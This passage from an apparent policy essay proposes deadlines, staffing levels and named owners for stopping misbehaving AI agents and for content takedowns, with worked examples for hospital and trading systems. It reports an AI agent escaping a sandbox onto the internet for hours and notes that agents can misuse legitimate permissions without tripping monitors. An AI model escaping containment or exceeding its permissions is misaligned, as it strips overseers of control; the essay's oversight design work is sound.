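| Harm builds up slowly | A person decides within days | A person decides before any stop, with time to investigate |

Saul (2026), who runs a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to attacks, recommends asking much the same questions before an incident. A company should know what it can isolate without breaking the services it runs, and what harm doing nothing would cause. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise want AI companies to set criteria and severity scores in advance.

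Somebody still has to grade each case, often with little information. A company may grade an incident as minor to avoid involving executives and regulators, while people who send complaints have an incentive to call them urgent. Legislators can reduce both problems by setting the grade in advance for a type of system, such as any agent that can make payments. Regulators can also check a random sample of the cases that companies grade as minor.

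### Suspending the deadline for hard cases

The EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content has an exception for orders that contain an obvious error or too little information. The platform must tell the authority, and the hour starts only when the platform receives the clarification it needs. A platform that can't tell which of two videos an order means can therefore ask instead of taking down both.

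Germany's NetzDG also let platforms take longer than seven days when the decision depended on facts, such as whether an accusation was true, or when they referred the case to a recognised self-regulation body. YouTube hardly ever referred a case, perhaps because applying its own rules was easier.

Companies can still use a suspension as an excuse for delay. A company should have to give its reason before the original deadline, and the extra time should have a fixed length. While it investigates, the company should hide material that could do serious harm, such as an intimate image. A regulator should also track how often companies use the exception, since a company that calls 60% of its cases hard is probably understaffed.

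### Penalties and deadlines for wrongful stops

A law can penalise wrongful stops as well as late ones. In the earlier cost example with one late review in a hundred, a wrong removal had to cost the platform about 10 more before review was worthwhile. Suppose the law makes the platform compensate authors who win an appeal, but authors appeal only 1% of wrong removals. The compensation would have to be 1,000 to add 10 to the average cost of a wrong removal, even if every appeal succeeded. A regulator that checked a random 5% of removals could add the same amount with a fine of 200 per mistake. Random checks also protect authors who don't know they can appeal.

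These penalties don't make hard cases easier, as Fiala and Husovec's maze experiment suggested. A company that risks a fine whichever way it decides might also stop hosting comments. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging a decision by how the person made it, so that someone who considered the evidence and answered the warnings has a defence if the decision turns out badly. That is fairer, but it rewards good paperwork, which a company can produce even for a decision nobody thought about.

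A deadline for restoring removed material helps the person affected more directly. Under US copyright law, a platform that wants full legal protection must restore disputed material 10 to 14 business days after the user formally objects, unless the complainant goes to court. That is far too long for an election post. A better rule for urgent speech would require a decision on the appeal within a day or two, and restoration within hours of a successful appeal. The platform would also need to keep a copy of what it removes, which the EU's terrorist content rules require for six months.

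This deadline doesn't help a user who never learns about the removal or how to contest it. For AI agents, it could also lead engineers to restart a system before they understand what it did. The deadline should therefore apply only to stops that someone has found to be mistaken, and an agent that did break out of its limits should have no restart deadline.

### Enough reviewers, and tests of their work

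A law can limit how many cases each reviewer handles. The US has done this for cervical cancer screening since the early 1990s, after newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers. A technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to examine that many, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The EDPS applies the same idea to automated decisions by recommending a maximum workload for each shift.

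A maximum can easily become a quota. The American rules forbid laboratories to use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target, presumably because regulators expected some would do so. Slides are also more alike than takedown orders or AI incidents, so a limit for orders or incidents would have to distinguish simple cases from difficult ones. Reviewers with plenty of time can still lose interest. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted to understand their responsibilities and how the AI reached its decisions, to contribute meaningfully, and to discuss the work with colleagues. An employer could provide some of that by alternating review with the ordinary work of the profession.

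Planted errors can show whether reviewers use their time. Many airports have software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. An AI company could also mix invented alerts into its reviewers' cases. With 100 invented alerts, a team that catches 70% of errors would usually score between about 61% and 79%, a range narrow enough to show a serious problem.

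Companies can game the test. Managers can warn the reviewers, choose easy errors, or repeat the same few until everyone recognises them. An outside body should therefore choose the cases and dates, and keep the answers from the company. Reviewers may still take more care when they suspect a test, so the results will tend to overstate how well they normally perform. A team that fails is almost certainly missing errors in its daily work too, but a pass is weaker evidence that a team normally catches them.

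### A named person and two published clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues apply some of these ideas to whole AI laboratories. They want every important decision to have a named owner, and each laboratory to identify who can stop its training runs, releases and deployed agents. The laboratory would also publish when the arrangement began and a number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It would show that somebody had used or tested the power to stop, or admit that nobody had.

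The last requirement is probably the most useful. Knight Capital had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty server. A laboratory can give many people the authority to intervene and discover during an incident that none of them knows how.

The proposal also covers agents that keep running after the person who set them up has moved on. Each agent would have an owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved. They call the figure rough because the survey was done for a company that sells tools to control agents. Expiry dates would remove many forgotten agents, although an employee with 500 renewals a month might approve them all at once.

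For each new generation of AI model, the laboratory would also publish how long the model took to build and to check. Build time runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Check time is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review it defined beforehand. The laboratory would state in advance which checks it must finish before the next major step.

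Suppose each model takes four months to build, the laboratory starts the next one immediately, and one team needs five months to check each. The team finishes checking the fourth model in month 24, just as the sixth is ready for release. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". With a second team, checking could keep up without slowing development. If the work can't be divided between teams, or nobody yet knows how to answer the questions a check must answer, the laboratory has to wait or proceed without answers.

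Rosenbacke and colleagues don't think there is a safe ratio between the two times, since a long review can still be worse than a short one. They also expect laboratories to manipulate the figures, for example by starting to count building time late or defining the review narrowly, so they want an outside supervisor to measure both times. Even then, the figures would be more useful for following one laboratory over several years than for comparing it with a competitor that defines a new generation differently.

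Naming one person has its own risks. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, which usually means stopping a system that might be dangerous. One person also can't be on duty for all 168 hours in a week, so the name has to come from a duty rota. No laboratory has tried the full scheme, and three of the four people who proposed it work on tools for this kind of decision review. But publishing a name, a rota and two durations would be easy, so a laboratory doesn't need much evidence before trying it.

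### Redrafting a one-hour rule

Suppose a law requires companies to "disable a misbehaving AI agent within one hour". *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a sandbox, a closed training environment, and ran for two and a half hours. OpenAI would have missed the deadline by 90 minutes if the hour started when the agent got out, but might have complied if it started when an engineer concluded that the agent was misbehaving. The rule also doesn't specify who decides what counts as misbehaviour, or when the agent may run again.

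A better version would have separate deadlines:

| Step | Deadline | Who acts | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | One minute after the agent trips a listed trigger | Software | The company has broken the rule and must stop the agent by hand |
| Decision | Four hours after the pause | A named person on duty | The agent stays paused and a named executive takes over the case |
| Reasoned review | Three days after the pause | Someone who did not make the decision | The agent stops again if it has restarted, and the company tells the regulator why the review is late |

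The triggers have to be events that software can detect, such as a connection to an address outside an approved list or the use of a password nobody gave the agent. The person on duty can restart the agent, restart it with fewer permissions, or keep it stopped.

Suppose a company has 200 pauses a day, and each decision takes 30 minutes. That makes 100 hours of review a day, which requires at least 13 eight-hour shifts. Because pauses arrive unevenly, it would be safer to have five people on duty day and night, which takes 15 shifts. If the pauses arrive at random, the earlier queueing formula implies that these five people would miss a four-hour deadline on about 0.2% of decisions and a one-hour deadline on about 27%. The automatic pause makes the longer deadline acceptable, because the agent can't do anything more while it waits.

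The reasoned reviews take more work. Suppose 190 of the 200 pauses are false alarms. If the company reviews the ten real cases and a random ten of the others, at two hours each, it needs another 40 hours, or five shifts. It could save much of this time by making its triggers more precise, though it would then risk missing real incidents.

All 200 pauses might also come at once. Deciding on them all within four hours would take 25 people, and few companies would have that many on duty at night. If one faulty update caused all the pauses, an engineer could find the fault and release the agents together. But one of the pauses could still be due to a real incident, so somebody should at least check for agents whose records don't match the fault.

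The one-minute limit applies only if the agent trips a trigger. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. An agent that misuses a legitimate permission might not trip any trigger. The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and a credible outside report should start the same four-hour deadline for a decision.

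Three days is enough to explain a decision but may not be enough to find the cause. OpenAI took about two months to understand the traffic its engineers saw in May. If the cause is still unknown on the third day, the reviewer should be able to say so and keep the agent stopped, or let it work without the access it misused. Serious cases also need an investigator from outside the company. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent investigation, and current rules in general don't reliably lead to one.

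### A hospital system and a trading agent

The redrafted rule would be dangerous for a hospital system that watches patients' vital signs and can also change the settings on their drug pumps. If the system changes a setting without permission, software should remove its control of the pumps within seconds, leave the pumps on the last settings a clinician approved, and alert the nurse in charge. The monitoring should stay on. If the ward has 20 patients and each manual check takes five minutes, one round would take a nurse 100 minutes, so switching off the monitoring without extra staff could leave patients unwatched for over an hour.

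A named clinician should therefore decide within ten minutes whether the monitoring can still be trusted, and turn it off only once staff have taken over. If the clinician misses that deadline, the case should go to a second one immediately. Meanwhile, the system should keep monitoring but not control the pumps, and staff should check the sickest patients by hand. The three-day review can stay as it is.

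A faulty trading agent can lose millions of dollars in a minute, so software should block an agent's new orders and cancel its unfinished ones within a second of the agent crossing a preset limit. But the firm may then hold shares that the agent meant to sell a moment later. A trader should decide within 15 minutes whether to keep or sell them, and if the trader is late, the firm's risk managers should make the decision.

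Restarting the trading agent is less urgent. If nobody has approved a restart within four hours, the agent should stay off until the next trading day. The firm loses some profit, but it is responsible for that loss because it chose how many reviewers to employ.

### Objections to provisional stops

Critics can reasonably object that provisional stops tend to become permanent. Suppose the company with 200 pauses a day has staff to decide only 180. The backlog grows by 20 a day, so after a month 600 agents are waiting and each pause lasts more than three days. If pauses lapsed after four hours instead, about 20 agents a day would restart without anyone examining them. Changing the default moves the harm from one group to another, and only more reviewers or fewer false alarms can remove it. Companies should have to publish how long their provisional stops have lasted, because a growing backlog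 would show up in those figures within days.

Another objection is that stopping a system can do harm. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to. The best protection is to build systems that staff can stop in parts, as the hospital did with the pumps, and to practise stopping them. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend regular drills, and having both people and AI systems test the controls before a company relies on them. In a drill, staff might discover that pausing one agent also stops the payroll. If a company can't build a partial stop for a system that many people depend on, software shouldn't be able to stop the whole system on its own.

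Small firms have a more practical complaint. A firm with two pauses a month has one hour of decisions to make, but it would need more than four full-time employees to keep someone on duty around the clock. If the pause harms only the firm, its agent can stay paused until the office opens. Several firms could also share a night service whose staff keep an agent stopped or restart it with minimal permissions. But a small company that supplies hospitals shouldn't get an exemption, because its size doesn't change the danger to patients. It should have someone on call or agree with each hospital on who will decide at night.

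Large companies also need staff available at night and on weekends. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the September escape happened on a weekend, after OpenAI had strengthened its security following the Hugging Face attack.

### Where no one needs to look first

Some decisions shouldn't have to wait for a person. Once a reviewer has confirmed that an image shows child sexual abuse, software should block exact copies immediately, because no context makes a copy acceptable. Software should also act first when a mistake would do little harm and staff could quickly undo it, as when it isolates a clerk's laptop or pauses an agent in a test. Emergency brakes and blocks on trades far above a firm's limit shouldn't need approval either, because the damage would happen before a person could answer.

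People should still choose the limits, check samples of the results and hear complaints. They should also be able to switch off the automatic rule when it goes wrong, as happened with the antivirus update that quarantined an essential Windows file.

A person should normally make the decision beforehand when an action is hard to undo and the case depends on context. Examples include deleting someone's only copy of their records, arresting a person because of a facial recognition match, and removing a disputed political post just before a vote. If there is no time for a person to decide, legislators should extend the deadline or require a milder first step, such as locking the records or limiting the post's spread.
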